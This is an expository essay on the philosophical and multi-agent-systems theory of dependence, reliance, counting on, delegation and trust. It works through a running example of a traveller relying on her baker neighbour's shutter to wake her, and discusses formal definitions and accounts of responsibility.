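# Reliance, counting on, delegation and trust: four ways of depending on another agent

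## What it means to depend on another agent

A person depends on someone else when she needs the other's actions to reach a goal, or can reach it more easily with them. Philosophers, economists, sociologists and computer scientists have written about this dependence, mostly under the heading of trust, but it takes several forms. People rely on others, often without noticing. They count on someone, which means expecting the other's contribution and building a plan on it. They delegate, which means handing over part of a plan that they could have carried out in some other way. They also trust, though philosophers disagree about whether trust is a further step in this series or a different kind of thing.

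One example can illustrate all of these. Ines takes five trips, and for each she must wake at 5 a.m. to catch a flight. Her neighbour Tom, a baker, raises a noisy shutter at that time every morning. On the first trip, the noise wakes Ines, but she does not know what woke her. By the second, she has noticed the shutter and plans on it waking her. On the third, she leaves her alarm off and lets the shutter wake her. On the fourth, she asks Tom to knock on her door, and he agrees. On the fifth, her alarm is broken and she has nobody but Tom to ask.

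### Agents, goals, plans and tasks

Much of the precise vocabulary for such cases comes from research on multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science that studies how programs, or programs and people, pursue their goals in a shared environment. An agent here is anything that has goals and can act on them. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) describes each agent by its beliefs (what it takes to be true), its goals (what it wants to be true), the actions it can perform, its plans (rules for combining actions) and its resources. Ines believes that her flight leaves at seven, and her goal is to be awake at five. Her plan runs from the alarm to the taxi to the airport, and her clock is a resource.

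An expectation is a belief about what will happen, held by someone who cares about the outcome. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, cognitive scientists who developed much of the theory of dependence, describe a positive expectation as a belief that agrees with a desire. They add in a footnote that someone can expect a thing to happen without knowing what causes it. Ines may be in that position on the first trip. If she has woken at five for weeks, she can confidently expect to do so again without knowing why she does.

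One agent depends on another for a task. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi define a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), in which α is an action and g is the state of the world that the action produces. They pair the two because whoever hands over an action also hands over some result of it, and whoever hands over a result also hands over at least one action, possibly without knowing which. Tom raises the shutter to open the shop, but Ines needs the same action for a different result, being awake at five. When she later asks him to knock, the action changes and the result stays the same. If she had only asked him to get her up somehow, she would have specified g and left α unspecified.

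### Dependence and the belief that one depends

Castelfranchi, Miceli and Cesta (1992), in *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, gave what they called objective dependence a crucial role in explaining why people interact as they do. The 2022 paper builds its definition of the relation on the notion of power. An agent has the power to do a task if it has the abilities and resources to bring about the result, in a given context and at a given time. Ines then depends on Tom for τ when two things hold together:

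- Ines lacks the power to do τ;
- Tom has the power to do τ.

The paper gives each agent a degree of ability between 0 and 1, which is its probability of succeeding at the task. An agent has the power to do the task if its degree of ability is above a high threshold σ, and lacks the power if it is below a second, lower threshold. Between the two, it is uncertain whether the agent has the power. So Tom can have the power to wake Ines even if his shutter jams now and then. When Ines is in a hotel in another city, he lacks that power, and she does not depend on him.

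This definition includes no condition about what anybody thinks. Tom opens his shop, and as a side effect he helps his neighbour catch a plane. Multi-agent researchers call it positive interference when one agent's action happens to favour another's goal. Patterns of dependence can form in this way, and *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (Castelfranchi, 1997) sets out to explain how they emerge without anyone being aware of them and then affect how the participants think and behave.

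Ines's belief about her dependence is separate from the dependence itself, and the same literature calls it subjective dependence. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *From Dependence Networks to Trust Networks*, point out that this belief can be "illusory and wrong". Someone may turn to a person who is unable to help, or may turn to another person when she could have managed by herself. Suppose Tom sold the bakery last month and the noise at five now comes from a street-sweeping lorry. Ines still believes that she depends on Tom, but she no longer does. Or suppose the alarm she thinks is broken has only come unplugged. In both cases her belief explains what she does, such as whose door she knocks on and what favours she offers in return, but whether she wakes up depends on the facts.

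It may be hard for anyone to know who really depends on whom. Falcone and Sapienza, in *Dependence Networks and Trust in Agents Societies*, built a simulation in which human and robot agents need one another to arrange 32 blocks on a table. The simulated humans can move cylinders and cones, and the robots can move cubes and spheres. Only an outside observer who controls the simulation knows the objective dependences, while the agents act on partial and sometimes mistaken beliefs. Nobody has that observer's knowledge outside a simulation, so any claim about who really depends on whom is an inference that can be false.

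One argument in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* is hard to reconcile with the idea that dependence holds regardless of awareness. The paper argues that an agent must believe it has the power to reach a goal in order to pursue it, and concludes that an agent unaware of a power does not really have it. Taken literally, this reverses the conclusion about the unplugged alarm. Ines does not know that the clock works, so she lacks the power to wake herself and really does depend on Tom. The problem can be resolved by separating being able to do something from being in a position to decide to do it. The clock would wake Ines if she plugged it in, and in that sense she does not need Tom. But because she believes she needs him, she will not try the clock, and she will act exactly as she would if she did need him.

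### Strong and weak dependence

An agent's dependence on another is strong when she cannot reach her goal without him, and weak when she could but does better with his contribution. Castelfranchi and Falcone make this distinction when they list what a person must believe in order to trust and delegate. She must believe either that she needs the other or at least that relying on him is better for her than not relying on him. While Ines has a working alarm, her dependence on Tom is weak, because the shutter only saves her the small chore of setting the clock. If the alarm is broken and nobody else is available, her dependence is strong.

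In their paper on levels of delegation, Falcone and Castelfranchi mention that an agent may depend strongly on another because it lacks expertise, physical skill, or local, up-to-date knowledge, or because it reacts too slowly. They were writing about software agents, which they expected to be useful mainly in such cases and less for taking over boring work that people could do themselves.

Not all published definitions include weak dependence. *From Dependence Networks to Trust Networks* covers only strong dependence, because it requires that the first agent either not own the necessary actions, plans or resources, or own them and be unable to use them. The 2022 paper's verbal definition also includes weak dependence, by adding the possibility that the agent's own means are "less convenient to use". Its formal version, however, still requires a lack of power, and an Ines with a working alarm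 lacks no power. Weak dependence is better understood as a comparison between two routes to the same goal, and the result depends on the drawbacks each route has for the agent. The shutter is worth something to Ines if she hates setting alarms, but it may be worth nothing if she does not mind. She can still be wrong about how the two routes compare. She might think of the shutter as a convenience with no drawbacks when it actually goes up a few minutes late and makes her miss the cheaper bus.

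In weak dependence the agent has a fallback, but it helps only if she uses it. On the first trip, Ines has a working alarm clock but has not set it, because she always seems to wake at five anyway. If Tom is ill that morning, she misses her flight, just as she would if she had no clock.

### Dependence networks

Tom also depends on other people, and they depend on others. A dependence network maps who depends on whom, and for which goal. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) gives the example of a laboratory with five researchers, each of whom has at least one paper to write or review. A telecommunications researcher wants to write a paper in his own field and can do every step himself, so he is autonomous for that goal. He also has to review a paper on signal processing, which only a colleague in that field can analyse, so he depends on the colleague for that goal. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi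 and Falcone, 2004) defines autonomy as relative in this way. An agent is autonomous from others with respect to a particular goal and a particular resource, and otherwise depends on them.

The laboratory also shows how dependences combine. The signal-processing researcher has a telecommunications paper to review, so these two men need each other for different goals. This is reciprocal dependence, and it leads naturally to an exchange of favours. In mutual dependence, two agents need each other for the same goal, so they have a reason to cooperate, and letting the other down is self-defeating. A third researcher, who works on multi-agent systems, cannot use the typesetting language LaTeX, but three of his colleagues can, and he needs only one of them. The 2022 paper calls this OR-dependence and contrasts it with AND-dependence, where the agent needs several others at once, as Ines needs both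 the taxi driver and the pilot.

OR-dependence complicates the distinction between strong and weak dependence. The researcher without LaTeX needs help to finish his paper, but not from any particular colleague, so he depends strongly on the group but not strongly on any one member. Similarly, a broken alarm would be enough to make Ines strongly dependent on somebody, but she would depend strongly on Tom in particular only if she had no one else to ask.

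Two more cases from the laboratory help clarify what counts as dependence. The telecommunications researcher must also review a paper on software engineering, which nobody there can analyse. He needs help but doesn't depend on anyone in the laboratory, because dependence requires another agent with the missing power. In the second case, a junior researcher wants to write a paper but has no plan. Sichman puts him in a separate category from dependent agents, but Falcone and Sapienza treat the lack of a plan as another dependence, on whoever can supply one. Their choice fits the definition better, since plans are among the things one agent can have and another can lack.

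How badly placed a dependent agent is depends partly on the competition. Falcone and Castelfranchi measure an agent's potential for negotiation over a goal by adding up, over the *l* agents who could provide what she needs, the fraction

1 / (1 + pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the number of other people who want the same thing from provider *i* when he cannot satisfy everyone. Say Ines needs a lift to the airport and two neighbours are driving there. Nobody else wants the spare seat in the first car, which contributes 1. Three other people want the only seat in the second, which contributes 1/4. Her total is 1.25. With a single possible provider it can never exceed 1. A parallel formula uses the numbers that the agent believes to be correct, and those are the numbers on which she will bargain.

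Networks of this kind change quickly as people come and go, acquire skills, use up resources, or discover abilities they did not know they had. A new goal is also enough to create a dependence. Ines did not depend on Tom until she booked an early flight and needed to be awake at five, and nothing about Tom had to change.

A description of who needs whom also leaves out how good each agent is at the task. Falcone and Sapienza varied dependence and competence separately in a simulated block world. When resources were scarce, agents that exploited their dependences did better even when their partners were untrustworthy. Trust mattered more where agents made little use of dependence. The simulation had no malicious agents, and trustworthiness meant only competence, so the finding is limited to trust in a partner's competence. It still shows that needing an agent and judging it competent can have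 separate effects.

### One vocabulary for several relations

In everyday English, we could say on almost any of these mornings that Ines relies on Tom, counts on him or trusts him, and several academic literatures use such words almost as loosely. Castelfranchi and Falcone discuss the economist Oliver Williamson's complaint that social scientists had come to use "trust" and "risk" interchangeably. Yet they use terms loosely themselves in the same paper, where they infer that one agent is delegating something to another directly from the fact that the first relies on the second. Elsewhere they hold that a person who does not feel dependent on someone cannot rely on him. In its broadest sense, however, reliance only means acting in a way that succeeds if something else does its part, whether or not one knows it. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,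 uses the word widely enough to cover relying on a chair not to collapse and on the weather not to turn cold, which many philosophers would not call trust. When one word covers all these relations, it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to another. Knowing that Ines depends on Tom does not tell us whether she chose to, or whether she could fairly feel betrayed if he slept in.

Four views of how trust relates to reliance have shaped the discussion. *Principles of trust for MAS* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998) sets out a layered account, which starts from reliance on objects and tools and builds up to trust between people. It treats trust as the state of mind behind a decision to delegate. The second view, which Castelfranchi and Falcone attribute to the sociologists Diego Gambetta and James Coleman, is that trust is a calculated bet, in which we think someone likely enough to act helpfully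 that cooperating with him is worth the risk. Philosophers such as Annette Baier and Katherine Hawley hold that trust is a special kind of reliance, one that can be betrayed and not merely disappointed. The fourth view is that trust is not a form of reliance, so one person can trust another without relying on him for anything.

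## Relying on something and counting on it

On her first trip, Ines goes to bed without setting the alarm, so she will catch her flight only if Tom's shutter goes up at five. She has never noticed the shutter. She still relies on it in the broad sense of the word, which has two conditions:

- the agent does something in order to reach a goal;
- what she does will reach the goal only if some process or other agent does its part.

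Both conditions concern the course of action Ines has taken, whereas dependence concerns her goal. She depends only weakly on Tom because her clock works, but she has not set it, so she relies completely on his shutter. A person can also depend on someone without yet relying on him. A researcher may need a colleague's help with a paper, but she relies on him only when she starts doing something that would fail without him.

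Reliance in this sense is everywhere. That same night, Ines relies on the ceiling staying up, the pilot staying healthy and every volcano under the flight path staying quiet. Nobody could plan with all of this in mind. People count on far fewer things than they rely on, because counting on something has further conditions:

- the agent has noticed the process or the other agent, and believes that her plan needs its contribution;
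- she expects the contribution, meaning that she believes it will come and wants it to;
- she builds her plan on this expectation, and would change the plan if she dropped it.

By the second trip, Ines knows that the shutter wakes her, so she books a taxi for twenty past five, expecting to be awake by then. Suppose Tom puts up a notice that he will not open on Thursday, the day of her flight. The closure threatens her plan equally on both trips. On the first, she could read the notice, go home and miss her flight, because she doesn't know that her plan depends on the shutter. On the second, she would realize she needed to set the alarm.

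Noticing and expecting are not enough without the third condition. Ines may also expect the church bell at six and enjoy hearing it, but if it stayed silent she would do nothing differently. But she can count on the shutter without thinking about it. After twenty flights she may book the taxi out of habit, and Tom's notice would still lead her to set an alarm. In *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2010) similarly describe routine and automatic forms of trust, in which the beliefs and goals of their full model are only tacit.

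Counting on something normally means relying on it and being aware of doing so, but a mistaken belief can lead someone to rely on one thing and count on another. If Ines thinks Tom makes the noise she depends on, but it really comes from the street-sweeping lorry, she relies on the lorry and counts on Tom, so she will look for notices in the wrong window.

### How Castelfranchi and Falcone use the words

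Castelfranchi and Falcone do not use the two verbs to mark this difference. In the first chapter of their book, they write that the trustor (the person who trusts) relies on the outcome of the other's action, and soon afterwards they describe the decision to trust as a decision to "count on" the other. In their account, relying also comes after an evaluation of the other person and a decision based on it, so it already involves awareness and corresponds to counting on. The division into an unaware layer and an aware one is therefore a reconstruction that draws on parts of their theory, such as dependence that nobody has noticed.

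Other writers on trust do not seem to have settled on a vocabulary either. Castelfranchi and Falcone reproduce Sandro Castaldo's count of the words in 72 definitions of trust, most of them from management and marketing research. "Rely" and related words occur 18 times, while "count on" is not in the list of most frequent terms. Castelfranchi and Falcone complain that such definitions often leave out the goal for which the trustor counts on the other. This omission is serious because the other's failure cannot set the trustor back unless the trustor has a goal.

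Castelfranchi treats counting on someone as a form of delegation in his glossary entry on "goal-delegation" in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*. On his account, an agent who has expectations about another's behaviour and counts on it to reach her goal allocates part of her plan to him, though he may be acting entirely for his own purposes and know nothing about it. In stronger forms, she actively assigns him the task through authority, an exchange or a request, and he accepts. Castelfranchi contrasts these forms with delegation in organisations, where the delegator also hands over powers, resources or responsibility.

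On this usage, Ines has delegated her waking to Tom by the second trip. This makes some sense, because Tom carries out a step of her plan whether he knows it or not. But it leaves no separate word for someone who plans on another's contribution without deciding to leave the job to him. On the second trip, Ines has found out what wakes her and arranged her morning around it, without thinking about the alarm. On the third, she thinks about the alarm and decides to leave it off. We can ask whether that decision was sensible and whether she had a real alternative. If we call both cases delegation, it is easy to ask the same questions about the second trip, when she made no such decision. Reserving "delegation" for cases of choice avoids this confusion, but it means that some of what Castelfranchi says about delegation in general will apply to people who are only counting on someone.

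### Reliance as an attitude

Philosophers of action usually use "reliance" in a narrower sense, closer to counting on, but they disagree about how much it requires. *An Analysis of Reliance* (2017) offers a demanding definition with six conditions. An agent A relies on Q only if (1) she does an action φ, (2) her goal is P, (3) by doing φ she achieves P only if Q holds, (4) she believes (3), and (5) she believes Q holds. The sixth condition concerns why she acts.

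The first three conditions alone define reliance in the broad sense. The fourth and fifth add the awareness that Ines lacked on the first trip. Because the third condition is about the facts, Ines does not rely on Tom in the lorry case, however sure she is that she does.

The philosopher Facundo Alonso treats reliance as entirely a state of mind. In *What is reliance?* (2014), he argues that it is an attitude that aims to guide thought and action sensibly, and that people typically form and revise it for practical reasons. In *Planning on a Prior Intention* (2020), he gives the example of a climber and a rope. If the climber relies on the rope to hold, he is disposed to deliberate, plan and act on the premise that it will. He forms the intention to climb down, thinks about how to do it and makes his first moves.

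Believing that the rope will hold would dispose him to do the same things, but Alonso holds that the two attitudes have different standards of correctness. A belief is correct if it is true, while reliance is correct if it gives what he calls "sensible guidance", meaning that it guides a person's reasoning in a way that serves her ends. Often it can do so only if what she relies on is true. A climber whose rope snaps, for example, does not get down safely. But a mathematician who assumes a claim in order to derive a contradiction from it relies on the claim, in Alonso's sense, even though she thinks it is false. Her reliance can still be correct, because the proof does not require the claim to be true.

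Alonso holds that even a confident planner is, strictly speaking, relying and not just believing. He argues that when a belief starts to frame someone's plans, it gives way to a state that we can assess by how well it serves those plans. This is one of the less convincing parts of the theory. Ines's belief that the shutter will go up at five seems to remain a belief even when it guides her booking of the taxi, and we can still ask whether it is true. His account of planning in doubt does not depend on this claim.

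Berislav Marušić (2017), in *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, takes a third view, on which reliance consists in action. Suppose that at dinner Ines has decided to let the shutter wake her but has not yet acted on that decision. Alonso could say that she already relies on the shutter, because she is disposed to plan on the premise that it will wake her. On Marušić's view, she starts relying on it only when she acts, for instance by going to sleep without setting the clock. Alonso and Marušić agree that practical reasons bear on reliance, so a person can rely on something because it is worth her while. Marušić therefore finds it puzzling that so many philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance, because we do not trust people on the ground that trusting them would be worthwhile.

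### Planning on what one does not believe

If reliance requires belief, nobody can rely on something while unsure that it will happen. Richard Holton describes relying on something as planning on the supposition that it will happen, and people can suppose things they do not believe. Alonso reaches a similar conclusion by considering intentions. J. David Velleman had asked why anyone would plan on his being in Chicago on Saturday if he himself was agnostic about whether he would be there. He concluded from this that intending to do something commits a person to its being true that they will do it.

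Alonso replies with a case. He intends to spend the weekend in Chicago, and shortly before flying he learns that airline workers are considering a strike. He no longer believes that he will be in Chicago, and he does not believe that he won't. He can still buy a ticket for Saturday's basketball game on the premise that he will be there. In his view, such a plan needs reliance on getting to Chicago, and belief is unnecessary. Alonso sets these necessary conditions for reliance of this kind to be justified:

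- the person has an end that the reliance could serve;
- she has good reasons to believe that relying is a means to that end;
- she lacks sufficient evidence that what she relies on is false.

Belief has a higher standard because it requires sufficient evidence in favour, so someone can sometimes reasonably plan on a thing that she could not reasonably believe. In a footnote, Alonso suggests that the third condition may be too strict and it might be enough to give the thing some chance above zero.

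One might object that the traveller has only a conditional plan, to go to the game if he gets to Chicago. Alonso accepts that people make such plans. A refundable ticket and a plan to cook at home if the flight is cancelled would provide for both outcomes. But he thinks a person can plan on the premise of success and protect himself against failure at the same time. To tell which kind of planning someone is doing, we have to ask what each step depends on to make sense. Alonso discusses Alfred Mele's example of a basketball player whose team is four points behind with three seconds left. The player thinks the team's plan will probably fail, but he already intends to explain it in an interview after the game. He can explain the plan whether or not it succeeds, so his intention does not rest on its success.

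Ordering a taxi is different, because it is wasted if Ines sleeps through. Suppose her alarm is broken, she has nobody else to ask, and Tom has been coughing all week, so she has no settled view about whether he will open. She values catching the flight at €300, after paying for the taxi, and a wasted taxi costs her €10. If *p* is the probability that the shutter goes up, then ordering the taxi is better than staying at home whenever

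300*p* > 10(1 − *p*)

which is true for any *p* above about 3 per cent. At 20 per cent she should order it, though she would be wrong to believe that the shutter will wake her. Alonso allows that reliance can result from a combination of probabilities and values like this one. On the definition in *An Analysis of Reliance*, by contrast, she does not rely on the shutter at all, because she does not believe that it will go up.

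Alonso's verdict seems better here. Ines knows that her plan needs the shutter to work, and she acts on the premise that it will. But it would be odd to say that she is counting on it. If a friend asked, she would probably say that she was hoping for the best. Counting on something includes expecting it, and so believing that it will happen, whereas a person can knowingly rely on something without believing that it will happen. Alonso thinks that overwhelming contrary evidence would make it hard, and perhaps unjustified, to rely on something whose truth one needs, but not impossible.

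The difference affects whether people look for alternatives. While Ines doubts the shutter, she has a reason to keep looking for another way to wake up. Once she counts on it, she stops looking, so its failure would do her more harm.

### Being counted on

Conte and Paolucci (2004), in *Responsibility for Societies of Agents*, list the costs of such failures. They study responsibility among people and software agents, and they describe counting upon a responsible agent as "something more than relying upon" it. In one of their examples, John cannot send an urgent fax himself, and his colleague Mary agrees to send it. He then stops concerning himself with it. On their definition, John counts on Mary when:

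- he believes that she has an obligation to send the fax;
- he wants her to meet that obligation;
- he believes that she will;
- he believes that she believes he is counting on her;
- he believes that the fax will go out at no further cost to him.

This definition is much narrower than the ordinary sense of counting on something. On the second trip, Tom has no obligation to wake Ines and does not know that he wakes her. The definition fits the fourth trip, when she asks him to knock and he agrees.

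According to Conte and Paolucci, a person who counts on someone else for a task loses three things if it does not get done: the effort of finding and engaging the other, alternatives that may no longer be available, and the goal itself, along with any further goals that depended on it. If Tom sleeps in on the fourth trip, Ines has asked a favour for nothing, it is too late to borrow an alarm clock, and she misses both the flight and the meeting it was for. Only the first loss depends on having engaged someone. If the shutter had been silent on the second trip, she would also have missed the flight and the meeting, and lost the chance to arrange something else.

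The agreement makes the person who accepts the task accountable for it. Conte and Paolucci say that if the fax fails, Mary must explain what happened and may have to repair some of the damage. Her responsibility depends on what she agreed to do. Sending a fax normally includes checking the printed receipt and trying again if it did not go through, but not phoning the recipient to ask whether the pages are legible, unless John asked for that and she accepted. By the same reasoning, Tom should probably keep knocking until Ines answers, but he need not check that she has got out of bed.

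The fourth condition on Conte and Paolucci's list looks circular, because they define it using the idea of counting on someone. It makes more sense alongside the philosopher Karen Jones's 2012 definition of trustworthiness, which Alfano and Huijts quote in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*. For Jones, one person is trustworthy towards another in some area if she is competent in it and would treat the fact that he is counting on her as a compelling reason to do what he is counting on her to do. If John believes that Mary knows he is counting on her, and thinks she is trustworthy in this sense, he has an extra reason to expect the fax to go out.

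Suppose Ines mentions to Tom, after the second trip, that his shutter wakes her for early flights. Tom already had reasons to open at five, such as the bread and his first customers. Now he has another, which may matter on a morning when those don't apply. If he decides to open late on Thursday, he has a reason to warn her. He has promised nothing, so on Conte and Paolucci's account he has no task to answer for. But they also recognise a more basic responsibility for harms that an agent could have foreseen and prevented. Once Ines has told him, Tom can foresee that she will oversleep if he opens late, and he could prevent it by knocking on her door.

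This threatens to make obligations too easy to create. Ines could tell Tom that she is counting on him for free bread, but that doesn't seem to give him much reason to supply it. Jones's definition is less exposed to this problem because it describes how a trustworthy person responds within a particular area. It does not imply that counting on someone always puts him under a duty. Something more urgent can also outweigh a good reason. In Conte and Paolucci's example, John has agreed to take the dog out for his mother, but he sees threatening men outside the house while his young sister is at home. He should stay with her, and he is probably not to blame for anything the dog does as a result.

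Tom may also understand that Ines is counting on him and not care. Alfano and Huijts stress that a person can know about someone's needs and dependence without treating them as a reason to act. They suggest that goodwill, concern for one's reputation or solidarity could provide the motivation. A hostile neighbour who learned that Ines needed his shutter might start charging her for it.

Suppose Tom fits the shutter with a motor and a timer. Ines can count on the timer just as she counted on Tom, and it may well be more punctual. But telling it about her flight would achieve nothing, because a timer cannot take her plans as a reason to do anything. If Tom knows that Ines is counting on him, that can make him more likely to raise the shutter. On the second trip he doesn't know, so her only evidence is how regularly the shutter has gone up before.

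## Delegation as counting on another by choice

On the third trip, Ines has an alarm clock that she knows works. At bedtime she picks it up, thinks of the shutter, and puts the clock back on the shelf without setting it. On the second trip she only counted on Tom, but this time she has compared two ways of waking up and decided to leave the job to him.

To make this choice, she only has to believe that she has an alternative. If the clock's battery died last week without her noticing, she still chooses the shutter over the clock, although she has nothing to fall back on. If she wrongly thinks the clock is broken, she has an alternative but makes no choice between the two. Falcone and Castelfranchi use "delegation" more widely, even for people who cannot do the task themselves.

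Having an alternative also raises the standard that Tom has to meet. When Ines had nothing to fall back on, a 20 per cent chance that the shutter would go up was enough to justify ordering the taxi. Now she could set the clock. With the values used earlier, waking up is worth €310 more to her than sleeping through, once the wasted taxi is included. Say the clock works 99 per cent of the time, and she would pay €5 to avoid hearing it. If *p* is the probability that the shutter goes up, she should leave the clock off only if

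310(0.99 − *p*) < 5

which is true when *p* is above about 97.4 per cent.

### Weak delegation, condition by condition

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the third trip weak delegation. The delegator asks for nothing and influences nobody. She simply builds into her plan something that the other person will do anyway. Falcone and Castelfranchi give six conditions, in which τ is the task, here the raising of the shutter together with its result, that Ines is awake at five:

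- (a) Ines has τ as a goal. She wants to be awake at five, and wants the shutter to go up because it will wake her.
- (b) She believes that Tom has the power to do τ. He has a key to the shop, a working shutter and a good arm.
- (c) She believes that he will do it in time. A shutter that went up at half past five would be no use to her.
- (d) She prefers to have τ done through Tom.
- (e) She has the goal that τ be done through Tom. The shutter is now a step in her plan, and not just something she would welcome.
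- (f) She has the goal of not doing τ herself, so she leaves the clock on the shelf.

If the delegate has a mind, Falcone and Castelfranchi add to (c) that the delegator believes the delegate intends to do τ. This fits Tom only in part. He intends to raise the shutter but not to wake Ines, since he does not know that she is asleep above the noise. The addition works if τ refers here only to the action, which their notation allows.

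Condition (d) also needs explaining, because Ines can wake herself. In a footnote, Falcone and Castelfranchi say that if Ines prefers to use Tom, she believes she depends on him, either for τ or for some broader goal that includes it. Ines's broader goal is to wake at five without hearing the alarm, and she needs Tom for that.

They call the first four conditions, (a) to (d), the "potential for relying" on the other, which they identify with the delegator's trust in him. Conditions (e) and (f) make up the "decision to rely". Someone can have the potential for relying without deciding to rely. For example, Ines could be sure of the shutter and prefer it to the clock, but still set the clock because her mother is staying and would worry.

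The goal in (f) depends on the one in (e). Ines wants to leave the clock alone only because she is leaving the job to Tom. If he puts up a notice that he will be closed, she drops both goals and sets the alarm. A person who refused to use alarm clocks would keep hers on the shelf regardless of the notice, and she would not be delegating anything.

### Prompting and agreeing

Suppose the flight is on a Monday, when Tom opens at six. The noise would come too late, so Ines orders a tray of rolls for her sister, who starts work early, and tells Tom that her sister will collect them at five. Tom opens an hour early to serve the sister. He has agreed to have the rolls ready, but nobody has asked him to wake anyone.

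This is mild delegation, in which the delegator brings about the behaviour she needs without reaching an agreement about the task. The category comes from *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 1998), which classifies delegation partly by how the two agents interact. *Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, 2007), which Castelfranchi co-wrote, uses a simpler division between passive and active delegation, based on what the delegator believes. In passive delegation, Ines thinks it possible that Tom will raise the shutter whatever she does. In active delegation, she believes that he won't unless she intervenes, so she has to induce him to do it. Ordering the rolls and asking him outright are both active delegation.

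Lorini and colleagues prove that active delegation implies an intention that the other person act, while passive delegation rules this intention out. The proof depends on their definition of intention, which requires a belief that one's own intervention is needed, so nobody can intend the sun to rise. On the third trip, Ines wants to be awake at five and has arranged her evening accordingly. Oddly, the definition implies that she does not intend to be awake, because she thinks Tom may wake her without her help.

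On the fourth trip, Ines asks Tom to knock on her door, and he agrees. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this strict delegation. Before she asks, Ines must have the goal, believe Tom has the power to do the task, and prefer to have it done through him. Tom must also believe he has the power. Unlike in weak delegation, she need not already believe that he will do it, because she can get that assurance from his answer.

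Once he agrees, the conditions become mutual beliefs. Both of them believe that the conditions hold, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. They include everything on the list for weak delegation, along with some new conditions about Tom:

- he is committed to Ines to wake her;
- he believes that being awake at five is a goal of hers;
- he intends to wake her, and to do it for her.

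Falcone and Castelfranchi use the term "adoption" for Tom's side of the arrangement. He has the goal because Ines has it, and only for as long as she does. If she tells him that the airline has cancelled her flight, he has no reason to knock, but he would still raise his shutter, because he does that for the bakery.

| What Ines does | What Tom knows | What he owes her | What she can blame him for |
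|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: leaves the clock off | Nothing about her plan | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mild: orders rolls for five | That someone will collect rolls at five | The rolls | Missing rolls, but not a missed flight |
| Strict: gets him to agree to knock | Her goal, and that she is leaving it to him | A knock at five, or a warning in good time | Failing to knock without a good reason |

In mild delegation, what each person can fairly complain about depends on how the delegator prompts the other. If Tom bakes the rolls and hands them out through the back door, he has done all he promised, even though Ines sleeps through it. If she had instead told him about her flight, hoping he would open early out of kindness, and he had let her think he would, she could reasonably be annoyed when he didn't. Tom may also have a complaint if he finds out that she ordered the rolls to get him out of bed.

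### Delegating by telling someone

According to Longin and Nguyen in *Delegation as a communicative act*, delegating is a directive speech act, an utterance meant to get the hearer to do something. In their main example, a man asks a mechanic to repair his car. He intends the mechanic to repair it and thinks this is possible. He also intends to let the mechanic know that he is relying on him and that the mechanic now has permission to work on the car. As the owner, he has the authority to give this permission, and the mechanic is forbidden to touch the car until he does.

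The mechanic can refuse. In a stronger form of delegation, the delegator creates an obligation by giving an order. For instance, a company's president might tell an employee to represent the company at a meeting with journalists. Before the order, the employee had no obligation to go.

When Ines asks Tom to knock on her door at five in the morning, she also gives him permission to do so. A neighbour who hammered on her door at that hour without being asked would owe her an apology, but she cannot complain about the noise once she has asked Tom to make it. Her request also entitles her to object if he fails to knock.

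Longin and Nguyen's account is less convincing in requiring that the action was forbidden until the delegator permitted it. This is true of repairing a stranger's car but not of most favours. If Ines asks a colleague to book a table for lunch, the colleague was already free to book one. Their formal definition also doesn't require acceptance. It covers only what the speaker does, wants and has the authority to permit, so Ines would count as having delegated the knock even if Tom said no. Falcone and Castelfranchi's strict delegation requires his acceptance, which seems right, because after a refusal Ines would go home and set her alarm.

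### Who answers for a delegated task

Tom knocks at five, as agreed, and wakes the family downstairs. When they complain, Ines can hardly reply that it was Tom who knocked. In *A Logic of Delegation*, Norman and Reed (2009) handle such cases by adopting the legal principle that whoever acts through another person has acted himself. The logician Brian Chellas had already turned this principle into an axiom.

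Their logic has one operator, T, for being responsible for the execution of an action, and another, S, for being responsible for the achievement of a state of affairs. An agent can be responsible for an action without performing it, for example by ordering someone else to do it. Ines is responsible for a state of affairs in which Tom is responsible for the knocking, or S(Ines, T(Tom, knock)). Two conclusions follow in their system:

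- T(Tom, knock): Tom is responsible for the knocking;
- T(Ines, knock): so is Ines.

Tom acquires responsibility while Ines keeps all of hers, so Norman and Reed's description of delegation as a "transfer" of responsibility is misleading here.

By the same reasoning, the kinds of delegation differ in what Ines must answer for. On the third trip, she does nothing to make Tom raise the shutter, so neighbours who hate the noise have no complaint against her. On the Monday, he opens early because of her order, so neighbours who value their one quiet morning have some reason to be cross with her, even though Tom never learned of her plan.

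These rules cover only things that get done, because in this logic an agent can be responsible for achieving something only if it happens. If Tom oversleeps and never knocks, nobody is responsible for achieving the knock, and blame depends on what each person had agreed to do. If Ines had promised to pick up her colleague Marta in the taxi, Tom would owe Ines an explanation, and Ines would still owe one to Marta.

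Norman and Reed also consider how far a person should be responsible for what someone else does later. In their example, a mental health consultant releases a patient, who goes home and murders his family. Under the weaker of two possible axioms, the consultant is responsible for the murder being possible, which might support a charge of negligence if he could have foreseen it. Under the stronger axiom, he could become responsible for the murder itself. Norman and Reed doubt that many social systems should adopt the stronger axiom, and they think legal systems generally do not accept it. Similarly, if Ines gives Tom a key to the building so that he can reach her door, and he later uses it to steal a bicycle from the hall, she may be guilty of carelessness but not of theft.

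A delegator can also address several people at once. Norman and Reed contrast "All of you stand up!", which each person must obey, with "Someone shut the door!", which one person can satisfy for everybody. If Ines asks Tom and his apprentice, "Could one of you knock?", only one of them needs to knock. But each may leave it to the other, so she would do better to name one of them.

### How much to leave open

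Ines can ask Tom to knock three times on the front door at exactly five, or just to get her up by then. Falcone and Castelfranchi call delegation closed when the delegator specifies the task completely, and open when she leaves some of it for the delegate to work out. In Norman and Reed's terms, the closed request makes Tom responsible for an action, and the open one for a state of affairs. Many requests fall in between, and no request to a person is entirely closed, because even when asked for three knocks, Tom has to judge how hard to knock.

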